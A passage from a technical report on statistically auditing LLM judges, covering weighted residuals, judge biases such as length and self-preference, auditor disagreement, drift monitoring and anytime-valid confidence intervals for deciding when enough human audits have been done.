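The remedy is to also audit a small random sample of the remaining replies. Suppose the company draws 50 of the 900 and finds 4 errors. Each sampled reply represents 18, so the company estimates 72 errors among the 900 and 124 in the whole batch. That gives an estimated error rate of 12.4% and suggests that the ranked audits caught 42% of the errors, close to the true values of 13% and 40%. But the estimate is rough because the sample is small. With 4 errors in 50, the 95% interval for the 900 runs from about 20 to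 173 errors, so the ranked audits could have caught from 23% to 72% of all errors.

The random sample also uses audits that could have gone to the ranked list. If the next 50 replies on the list contained 15 errors, the company would correct about 11 fewer errors in exchange for its estimate. But the sample might catch confident errors that all of its judges share, which the ranking puts near the bottom. The company should record which audits came from the list and which from the random draw, because treating them as one sample would bring the bias back.

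## What the residuals show about judge bias

The audits used to correct a judge's average score also show what kinds of errors it makes. The mean residual measures the judge's bias. It is negative if the judge is too generous and positive if it is too harsh. The spread of the residuals measures how unreliable the individual scores are. If every residual were −0.10, the company could fix the judge by subtracting 0.10 from each score. If half were +0.50 and half −0.50, the judge would have no bias on average, but every score would differ from the expert's by 0.50.

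A mean residual near zero can therefore hide many errors. In the running example, the mean is only −0.01, even though 130 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The variance of 0.13 does reflect these errors.

The 1/π weights are as necessary for diagnosing judge bias as they are for estimation. Without them, the mean residual over the company's 220 audits is about +0.10, which makes the judge look harsh when it is slightly generous.

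Residuals often have opposite signs at low and high judge scores. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people gave higher ratings than the judge where the judge's ratings were low, and slightly lower ratings where they were high. Any noisy judge tends to produce this pattern. A pass/fail judge always does, because the residual can only be 0 or −1 for a passed reply and 0 or +1 for a failed one. To find out what the judge favours, the company has to group replies by something other than judge score, such as their length or which chatbot wrote them.

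### Comparing candidates

Suppose the company audits the two chatbots from the first section and gets these weighted estimates:

| | Average judge score | Mean residual | Standard error | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Second chatbot | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The judge overrates the first chatbot by 8 points more than the second. The standard error of that difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 2.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 13.5 points. This is good evidence that the judge's bias differs between the chatbots. The evidence that the second chatbot is better is weaker, because its corrected lead is only 4 points with the same standard error, giving an interval from −1.5 to 9.5. The company knows that the judge's 4-point lead for the first chatbot is wrong, but not yet which chatbot is better.

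Two chatbots' mean residuals can differ even if the judge favours neither. Suppose a judge compresses its scores, so that a true difference of 10 points becomes 8. If one chatbot is truly 40 points better than another, their mean residuals will differ by 8 points no matter who wrote the replies. The corrected averages will still be right, but the company would be wrong to say that the judge prefers one chatbot's style.

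Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these effects with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's rating = leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the output) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

The coefficient β allows for judges that compress their scores into a narrow range, γ measures self-preference and λ measures preference for the judge's model family. The human rating is needed because a judge that gives its own outputs high marks may have produced the best outputs. The study used 5,364 outputs from nine models, which also served as the judges. Three trained annotators rated each output. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own outputs higher than the human ratings would predict, and also favoured models from their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own outputs lower.

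Noise in the human ratings can look like self-preference because it makes the regression underestimate β, and γ then absorbs part of any real difference in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, so some of their apparent self-preference may be quality that the annotators missed. This explanation fits less well for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also favoured its own outputs.

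*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) runs a similar regression with the average rating of the other judges in place of human ratings. This requires no human work, but it cannot detect a preference that all the judges share.

### Segments and features

The same weighted average works for any segment, as long as the sum and the divisor cover only that segment's outputs. Suppose half of the 1,000 replies in the running example are long, and the errors fall like this:

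| | Replies | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 60 | 10 | −0.10 |
| Short | 500 | 10 | 50 | +0.08 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 60 | −0.01 |

The judge is too lenient on long replies and too strict on short ones, but the overall mean shows neither bias. Without weights, the company would miss the leniency on long replies, because its audits of them would find about 6 wrong passes and 5 wrong fails, a nearly even split.

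A bias like this favors some candidates over others if their replies differ in length. The judge would overrate a chatbot by 6.4 points if 80% of its replies were long, and underrate it by 4.4 points if 80% were short.

A full diagnosis has three steps:

1. Calculate the weighted mean residual for each candidate.
2. Do the same for each segment, and for each candidate within a segment if there are enough audits.
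3. Regress the residuals on several features at once, with each audit weighted by 1/π. Useful features include length, formatting, topic, model family and, if the judge compares pairs, the order of the two answers.

The second step matters because a judge can be generous on one kind of task and harsh on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared three leading models with physicians as graders of medical answers. GPT-5 was the most generous model on one set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On another set, the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, it gave an average score of 59%, 15 points below the physicians' average.

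The regression helps separate features that occur together, such as length and formatting, and can find a bias that the usual checks miss. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three language models and three people scoring 120 requests written by learners of English from 0 to 5, and made the models reward length for its own sake. The models' combined scores correlated 0.88 with the human average, and the two means were almost identical. Kishore then regressed the gap between model and human scores on length and recovered the bias. The models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words).

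### How many audits a segment needs

Segment estimates need many audits. With a 13% error rate and a mean residual near zero, the variance is about 0.13, so a standard error of 2.5 points takes

n = 0.13 / 0.025² ≈ 208

uniformly drawn audits in that segment. Ten segments would need about 2,080, more than twice the number of replies in the batch. If the company spread 220 audits evenly over ten segments, each estimate would have a standard error of 7.7 points and a 95% interval about 30 points wide.

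Comparisons between segments are even less precise. With 208 audits in each of two segments, the estimated difference has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the true difference were 5 points, the company would detect it only about 29% of the time.

Finding no errors in a small segment is also weak evidence. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, reports that researchers checked a random 20% of the automated judges' verdicts and agreed with 261 of 272. All 11 disagreements were among the 245 verdicts from one benchmark, with none among the 27 from two others. But if the judges had the same 4.5% error rate on those two benchmarks, a check of 27 verdicts would find no errors about 29% of the time.

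Testing many segments creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the company tests 20 segments at the usual 5% level and the judge is unbiased in all of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (assuming independent tests). The company could use the common rule of dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The 8-point difference between the two chatbots has a p-value of about 0.005. That is convincing if the company set out to compare those two, but less convincing if it picked them because they had the largest difference among 20 pairs.

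A better remedy is to use the first round to identify possible biases, then test the few largest on fresh audits. Fresh audits also give a fairer estimate of each bias, because a segment that stands out among 20 usually does so partly by chance. All the new audits can go to the suspected segments, as long as the company records their π.

### Testing what caused a bias

Residuals can correlate with reply length even when length does not affect the judge's verdicts. For example, long replies might mostly concern refund disputes, and the judge might pass them wrongly because it lacks the refund policy. Telling it to ignore length would not fix those errors. Adding topic to the regression would help in this case, but only if the company had thought of topic as a possible cause.

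A more direct test is to change the suspected feature while keeping the content the same. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a change in a judge's average score after edits that preserve an answer's facts and logic. To test for length bias, the company could add a few empty transitional phrases to a sample of replies and have the judge score both versions.

Such an edit can also change how good the reply is, so experts should also compare some of the pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with versions that used headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. If people's preference reflects real readability, only the excess over 57% is bias. But the 57% is a rough estimate because it comes from two annotators and 30 pairs.

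The effect of model identity is harder to test, because changing which model writes an answer also changes the answer. *Judging the Judges* acknowledges that a judge's preference for one model's answers may reflect their quality.

### Which biases persist

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used controlled edits to test 18 judges. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 kinds of bias and starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. In some tests they made the worse answer more attractive in an irrelevant way, such as by lengthening it, adding a citation or improving its formatting. In others they changed the order of the answers, told the judge that most people preferred the worse one, or added a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better one.

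They distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts "7 × 7 = 36" has misjudged quality, but an irrelevant feature may not have caused the mistake. Their bias sensitivity rate therefore includes only pairs that the judge got right before the edit, and gives the share it got wrong afterwards.

Length, position and attractive formatting affected judges most consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall sensitivity rate, 10.2%, but formatting reversed 22.1% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. Two scoring models built on Llama 3.1 8B were each about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one had a sensitivity rate of 23.3% and the other 11.4%.

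The sensitivity rate also mixes bias with unreliability. If a judge is unsure about a pair, almost any rewording may change its verdict, and some of those changes will be from wrong to right. The last column here, calculated from the paper's counts, subtracts the wrong-to-right changes.

| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Sensitivity rate | Net loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
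| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | 476 | 273 | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 |

The edits pushed GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly towards the worse answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the changes cancelled out. The net figures may understate the bias, because for most edits the researchers kept only pairs that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still judged correctly after the edit.

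JudgeBiasBench can find only the biases on its list. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A teacher model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, and the judge explains the verdicts it gets wrong. The teacher then proposes biases that could account for those explanations. BiasScope tests each proposed bias on a separate dataset, JudgeBench, and keeps it if the judge's error rate rises. The biases it found include a preference for unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly.

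Using separate test data is a good safeguard, but BiasScope accepts any rise in the error rate, however small, so a harmless rewrite could pass by chance about half the time. The finding that stronger judges have fewer biases is therefore hard to interpret. BiasScope found 48 biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 19 in the largest, but the smallest model was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing, so many of its 48 may be chance results.

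Length may also explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues suggest. On another dataset, the rewrites raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%. When they cut the rewritten answers to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length was not the main cause, even though shortening the answers removed most of the increase. Shortening an answer also removes some of its tempting content, so the test cannot show whether length was the main cause.

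JudgeBench-Pro is a harder benchmark built using ten of the biases. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on 74.7% of its pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. The benchmark includes only pairs on which Qwen3-32B had already chosen the wrong answer whichever answer came first, so these figures don't estimate everyday error rates.

Newer judges seem less easily swayed by length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had 15 judges compare answers made up of true and false statements, some padded with empty elaboration. According to their fitted model, if order had no effect, Llama 3.1 8B would choose a padded answer over an equally good unpadded one about 86% of the time, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.1 and 51% for Claude Opus 4.8. Order still mattered, however. The same model implies that GPT-5.1 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 72% of the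 time and Opus 4.8 about 80%, although the Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 answers.

### When correcting for a bias helps

A team that suspects a length bias may want to remove it from the scores. Xu and colleagues show that a judge's comparisons do not contain enough information to do this. They use a standard model for comparisons, in which

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (θ_A − θ_B) + c × (x_A − x_B) + κ

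Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge prefers elaboration. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c.

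The usual software still produces a "debiased" ranking because it assumes that elaboration and quality are unrelated. The correction improves the ranking when this is roughly true, but makes it worse when better answers are longer.

| Data | Is length a sign of quality? | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, judged by Llama 3.1 8B | No | Share of the best five found | 50% | 82% |
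| Same, judged by GPT-5.1 | No | Share of the best five found | 100% | 100% |
| Same, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Share of the best five found | 93% | 87% |
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs built to mislead | No | Agreement with people | 58% | 86% |
| SummEval, news summaries | Yes | Share of the best found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | Yes | Share of the best two found | 58% | 52% |

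For LLMBar, the researchers fitted the correction to human labels, so that row shows what is possible with labels. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to avoid relying on the assumption. One is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that the quality terms cancel and the verdicts measure c directly. The other is to check the correction against a few trusted labels and use it only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

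They tested this check 6,000 times for each number of labels, using five judges and 60 sets of answers. With five labels, it twice approved a correction that should not have been applied. With ten or more it never did, although with only 60 sets the true rate could be as high as 6%. It was much worse at approving helpful corrections, approving 34% of them with 10 labels and 59% with 40. A team using this check will therefore rarely do harm, but will often leave a real bias in place.

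Another common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the feature. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests increasingly strong instructions to ignore citations and warns that they can make a judge call ties between answers that differ in quality. The gap between candidates then shrinks along with the bias, so a team should check both after changing a prompt.

If a company only needs an average and its audits were properly drawn, it can usually avoid deciding whether length is a real sign of quality. It can include length in the calibrated judge score and apply the weighted formula, which stays unbiased either way.

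### Errors by the auditors

So far every gap between judge and expert has counted as the judge's error. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong on 13% of replies and the expert on 5%, independently of each other. On a pass/fail question they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.1235 + 0.0435 = 0.167

They disagree on 16.7% of replies, and 0.0435/0.167, or about a quarter, of those disagreements are the expert's errors. The share rises quickly as the judge improves:

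| Judge's error rate | Replies on which they disagree | Share of disagreements that are the expert's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 16.7% | 26% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

A segment where the judge is nearly always right will therefore appear to have an error rate of about 6%, mostly because of the auditors' mistakes.

Expert errors also affect the corrected average, because the weighted formula estimates the average expert verdict. If 69% of replies are good and experts misjudge 5% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones, they will pass 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05, or 67.1%. These errors shrink differences between chatbots by a tenth, for example from 4 points to 3.6, but the ranking stays the same as long as experts are equally accurate on each chatbot's replies.

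The company can estimate its experts' error rate with repeat audits. It draws a random subset of the audited replies and gives them to a second expert, who sees neither the first verdict nor the judge's. If both experts have the same error rate e and err independently, they will disagree on a share d = 2e(1 − e) of the replies, so

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5%, but with only 100 repeat audits, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

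Repeat audits also show how much agreement a judge could reasonably achieve. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses, and a second relabelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. The two experts' agreement on the main outcome, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.54. The judge's agreement with the first expert was 0.52. The categories were hard for people to apply too, so the judge's kappa is less poor than it would look on its own.

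### How often experts disagree

Annotators disagree much more on some tasks than on others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians from a panel of ten agreed about 84% of the time on whether an answer was correct, with an average kappa of 0.61.

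*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met particular medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. If every disagreement came from a mistake and all physicians were equally reliable, each would be wrong about 13% of the time, the same error rate as the invented judge in the running example.

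The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main reason physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreement, but cases with genuine medical uncertainty had no more disagreement than others. For a team with noisy auditors, giving them more context may help more than replacing them, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

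Some disagreements have no right answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts judging subjective qualities may differ because they interpret the task differently. In that case, Y is best understood as the average verdict of a particular group of experts, and a second audit shows how varied that group is.

Disagreement among people can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which six people rated how well 400 programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the median human rating, and the raters scored 0.69 against each other. This comparison favoured GPT-4 because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. Comparing each person with the median of the other five gave an agreement of 0.78, above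 GPT-4's 0.75. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

Looking only at disputed cases distorts the comparison further. On code summaries that human raters had scored differently, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the pooled ratings far more closely than individual raters did. He et al. then replaced the judge with a human rater and used the remaining raters to pick the disputed cases. The human rater showed a similar lead, so the lead came from selecting disputed cases.

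### Settling disagreements

When two experts disagree, a third can decide or the two can discuss the case, which is called adjudication. A company with few audits to spare may want to adjudicate only the replies on which judge and expert disagree. In the example with error rates of 13% and 5%, a perfect adjudicator would then correct all of the expert's errors except on the 0.65% of replies that both judge and expert got wrong. The judge's measured error rate would be 12.35%, slightly below the true 13%.

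The bias is small here only because the experts' errors are independent of the judge's. If the experts and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, more errors go undetected, and each one makes the judge look more accurate than it is. A second audit of a random sample of the cases where they agree shows how large this problem is.

Adjudicators, like auditors, should not see the judge's reasoning before making their own decision. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people rechecked cases where a dataset's label and two language models did not all agree. They worked separately at first, but both could see the original label and the models' explanations, which could have swayed them in the same direction.

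Adjudication rules can affect the result, so the size of that effect is worth reporting. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators graded 60 replies from one model and disagreed on 18, but only two of those disagreements crossed the threshold that mattered for the main result. Where the adjudicator had not seen a disputed reply, the paper used the lower grade, which worked against its reported effect. It also recalculated the main result under every available set of grades.

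### Biases that auditors share

Repeat audits cannot reveal a bias that all the auditors share. If every expert favors long replies, the two experts will agree, and a judge that also favors them will have residuals near zero. The Nectar data in the table above may be an example. The "true" ranking there came from GPT-4, which also tends to reward detail, so the drop from 58% to 52% doesn't prove that the longer answers were better.

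The choice of auditor can determine whether a judge looks biased. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians reviewed 50 answers for appropriate uncertainty and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.47). All four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A team that relied only on the other clinician would have measured a different amount of leniency.

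Chehbouni and colleagues recommend reporting the backgrounds of the people behind an evaluation. They cite a study in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

Evidence from outside the group of auditors can help. The company could add replies with known correct verdicts, such as a polished reply that misstates the refund policy, and count how many auditors pass them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly planted deliberately damaged answers and had a more experienced team re-rate 210 outputs. The company could also check whether customers who received "good" replies had to contact it again.

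### Tracking residuals over time

A judge's bias can change after the company has measured it. The provider may update the model, someone may edit the prompt, or the replies may change. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose agreement with people simply because it is scoring new kinds of cases.

A shift in the residuals from fresh audits can come from a change in the judge or in the replies it scores. To separate the two, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of outputs with human labels, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in their average residual must come from the judge. If the residuals from fresh audits shift and those from the fixed set don't, the company should look for a change in the replies or in how strictly its auditors are marking.

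In Li's tests, a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through was correctly identified as a change of judge in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was correctly identified in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tested the common practice of running an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test was another chance of a false alarm. An anytime-valid method avoids this problem.

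*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly audit in which people review a fresh sample of about 300 explanations of why a service recommended a title. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. The judge stayed within its permitted range every week of a large online trial. That range widens when human reviewers disagree more, which is fair but makes a real decline harder to notice on difficult material. Samples of this size also miss small changes. With a 13% error rate and uniform sampling, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 2.9 points. However, the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement figures had not revealed, including gaps in the grading instructions.

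## Deciding when enough audits have been done

Audit results usually come back a few at a time, and a company that watches them will want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. The ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only if the company calculates it once, at a point fixed in advance. Each further check gives the company another chance to stop on a misleading result.

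Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and the company stops and declares a winner the first time a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The table gives the chance that the company ever declares a winner, assuming equally spaced checks and normally distributed averages.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
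| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of declaring a false winner grows by less than 5 percentage points per check because successive checks share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as checks continue. False winners declared early also appear to lead by a wide margin. If experts pass 70% of each chatbot's replies, a company that declares a winner after 20 audits of each must have seen a difference of about 28 percentage points.

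Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is risky too. If the judge is wrong on 13% of replies, there is a 6% chance that the first 20 random audits find no errors. The observed residuals then don't vary, so the ordinary interval has zero width and the company stops with complete confidence in the judge. A company that has committed to 200 audits can look at the results as often as it likes, provided it does all 200 and reports the interval calculated from all of them.

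### A fair bet against the true value

An anytime-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, is built so that, with probability at least 95%, it contains the true value at every check, however many there are. The company can therefore stop auditing whenever it wants, for any reason.

The idea behind these intervals is a bet. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a chatbot's replies, and a sceptic doubts that experts would pass so many. The sceptic starts with $1. After each randomly chosen audit, the stake is multiplied by 0.875 if the expert passes the reply and by 1.5 if the expert fails it. If the true pass rate is 80%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

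0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1

A sceptic who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If more than 1 in 20 sceptics reached $20 and stopped there, their money alone would push the average above $1, which can't happen when the bets are fair. This result, called Ville's inequality, applies to the whole run of bets rather than to one chosen moment.

If the true pass rate is 70%, the stake tends to grow. It is worth $16.70 after 100 audits with 70 passes and 30 fails, and $22 after 110 audits with 77 passes and 33 fails. The company can then reject a pass rate of 80%. To get an interval, it runs a similar bet against every possible pass rate and keeps the rates whose bets have never reached $20.

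The ordinary interval would typically exclude 80% after about 81 audits, compared with 107 for this bet. Even the 107 is optimistic, because 0.875 and 1.5 are the best multipliers for a true rate of 70%, which the company doesn't know in advance. In practice, it has to use earlier audits to decide how to bet, or divide the first dollar among several bets. But the company can stop much sooner when the judge is badly wrong. With a true rate of 50%, the best bet would reject 80% after about 14 audits.

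### Intervals built on the worst case

Selective auditing makes the betting harder because a single audited error can count many times. Ao and colleagues handle this in the November 2026 version of their paper with two intervals for each candidate, one for the average judge score and one for the average weighted residual.

1. The judge score F lies between 0 and 1, so its range is 1.
2. The weighted residual is (Y − F)/π for an audited output and 0 for any other. It lies between −1/floor and +1/floor, so its range is 2/floor. With an audit floor of 5%, the range is 40.
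3. A quantity with a given range cannot have a variance above range²/4. Over n outputs, the total is therefore at most V = n × range²/4.
4. The half-width of each interval is √(2U × ln(2/(αw))) / n. Here U is V rounded up to a power of 2, α is the chance of error allotted to this interval, and w is a factor explained below.
5. The two half-widths are added. The 5% chance of error is split equally between the two intervals, and among the candidates if there are several.

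The rounding in step 4 comes from the proof, which uses a different bet each time V doubles. Each bet gets a share w of the allowed error. If U is 2 to the power j, w is about 0.61/(j + 1)², and the shares add up to 1.

For one chatbot with 1,000 judged replies and a floor of 5%, V is 250 for the judge scores and 400,000 for the weighted residuals. The half-widths are 0.07 and 3.4. If the corrected pass rate is 70%, the interval runs from about −275% to 415%. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take nearly 5 million replies.

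A better judge would not narrow the interval, even if every residual were zero, because the formula contains only the number of outputs, the floor and the allowed error. Ao and colleagues also give a version for calibrated judge scores that needs only one interval, but its range is still 39 at a 5% floor.

Their own test shows this with four candidates whose true pass rates are 70%, 65%, 55% and 50%. The judge gives the second-best candidate the highest average score, 0.80, and the best one the lowest, 0.58. The floor is 5%, but after each candidate's first output the procedure audits either 10% or 40% of outputs, depending on their type. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, and its last column shows how far the leading candidate's true pass rate fell below the best candidate's.

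| Outputs judged | Mean interval width | Runs stopped | Shortfall of the leader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.30 | 0% | 6.9 |
| 250 | 32.16 | 0% | 5.2 |
| 500 | 22.29 | 0% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.89 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 11.11 | 0% | 1.3 |

Every interval contained the true value in every run, which is easy for an interval wider than 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating the best two candidates, which are 5 points apart, would require intervals about 0.05 wide. Since the width falls roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, that would take something like 100 million outputs. The estimates themselves were useful with far fewer outputs, as the last column shows.

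Most of the excess width comes from the worst-case assumption rather than from the freedom to stop at any time. With 500 of the 2,000 outputs audited, an ordinary 95% interval for the best candidate would be about 0.22 wide, so the anytime-valid intervals are about 50 times as wide. The assumed variance of the weighted residual is 400, whereas the variance of the corrected score is about 1.5. Since width scales with the square root of variance, this difference accounts for a factor of about 16. Repeated checking, the comparison of four candidates and the rounding in the formula account for the remaining factor of about 3.

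These results are hard to reconcile with the early stopping that Ao and colleagues report in the March 2026 version of the paper. The intervals in its main text use a slightly different formula but the same range of 2/floor. In its main simulation, the average cost of uniform auditing at a 10% rate covers only about 517 outputs across all four candidates. Even if half of those came from one candidate and the floor was 10%, the highest it could have been, the stated formula gives that candidate a half-width of at least 2.8, while the best two candidates were 0.1 apart. The live test with two models stopped even sooner.

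Intervals that wide cannot have stopped those runs, so the experiments must have used narrower ones or another stopping rule. They may have used bounds that adapt to the observed variance, which can shorten a run according to the March version. The savings reported for variance-based auditing therefore cannot have come from the intervals defined in the main text. The March version also reports a coverage test, in which 95% intervals contained the true value throughout in 98.8% of 1,000 simulated sequences. But the test used pass/fail outcomes without judge scores or audit weights, so it left out what makes the intervals so wide.

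### Narrower intervals from the observed variation

The remedy is to let the bets respond to how much the scores vary in practice. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose a method of this kind called AAELI. To test a possible true average μ, it starts from a score for each output that averages zero if μ is correct:

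(A/π) × (Y − μ)

As before, A is 1 for an audited output and 0 for any other. This score ignores everything the judge has to say about unaudited outputs. AAELI therefore subtracts a multiple of a second term,

(A/π − 1) × h

where h can be any number known before the audit, such as a judge's raw score or a prediction of the expert's score. The second term averages zero for any h, so it cannot bias the result, but a well-chosen multiple cancels much of the noise. The calibrated formula from earlier in the report is a special case. It uses a constant and the calibrated score m as two values of h, and combining the terms gives m − μ + (A/π) × (Y − m).

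AAELI learns from past audits how to combine the terms into a single score, and bets on that score. Betting on each term separately would also be valid but would widen the interval, because the method has to allow for not knowing the best bet in advance. For n outputs, this allowance grows as log n for a single score and as 3 × log n for three. If AAELI learns a poor combination, the interval is wider than necessary but still valid.

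The method first audits every output with the same probability until it has at least 30 human labels. It then sets the audit probability π in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of the human label, given everything known before the audit, but never below the floor. This is the variance-based rule for a judge whose scores have already been calibrated.

Gao and colleagues prove the guarantee without assuming that the judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent. A team can therefore put several judges' scores into h even if the judges share most of their errors, though correlated judges will narrow the interval less. The method does assume that outputs are independent draws from an unchanging population. If the chatbot's users start asking different questions halfway through the audit, there is no longer a single average for the interval to contain.

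Tests of AAELI used three language-model judges and covered user votes from Chatbot Arena, the political leaning of news articles and misinformation in news. On Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval width of 0.10. RASI, the strongest competing method, needed about 1,100, so AAELI used 21% fewer.

That is a useful gain over other anytime-valid methods, but constant checking still takes many audits. A width of 0.10 means 5 points either way. A simple random sample of 385 human labels, without a judge, gives at least that precision if an ordinary 95% interval is calculated once at the end. A company that knows how much precision it needs and would gain little from stopping early should fix the number of audits in advance.

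The company could also compromise by planning four checks and using a 98.75% interval at each one. The chance that any of the four intervals misses the true value is then at most 4 × 1.25%, or 5%, and the intervals are only 27% wider than ordinary ones. Matching the precision of a single ordinary interval at the last check would take about 62% more audits, but the company could stop at any of the first three checks if the result was already clear.

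### Audits that come back late

An expert may take hours or days to return a verdict, while the judge keeps scoring new outputs. Analysing only the verdicts returned so far biases the results if the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose experts can approve a good reply in a minute but need a day to document a bad one. The audits returned on the first day would then include only good replies.

Ao and colleagues deal with this by keeping every judged output in the divisor, adding only the returned residuals, and widening the interval to cover whatever the missing ones might be. A pending audit can add at most 1/floor to the sum of weighted residuals, in either direction. The extra half-width is therefore

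pending audits / (floor × outputs judged)

With 20 pending audits, a floor of 5% and 1,000 outputs, the interval widens by 20/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points, on each side. This makes it useless even if it was narrow before. The guarantee holds even when bad outcomes take longer to review.

This is also a worst case, which the company can usually improve on. It has recorded π for each pending audit and can use those values in place of the floor. If all 20 replies had a 50% chance of being audited, the extra half-width is 20 × 2/1,000, or 0.04. If the judge passed all of them, their residuals can only be 0 or −1, so only the lower end of the interval has to move. If the number pending stays constant, the extra width shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of outputs, faster than the rest of the interval. At 10,000 outputs, 20 pending audits add 0.04 even by the original formula.

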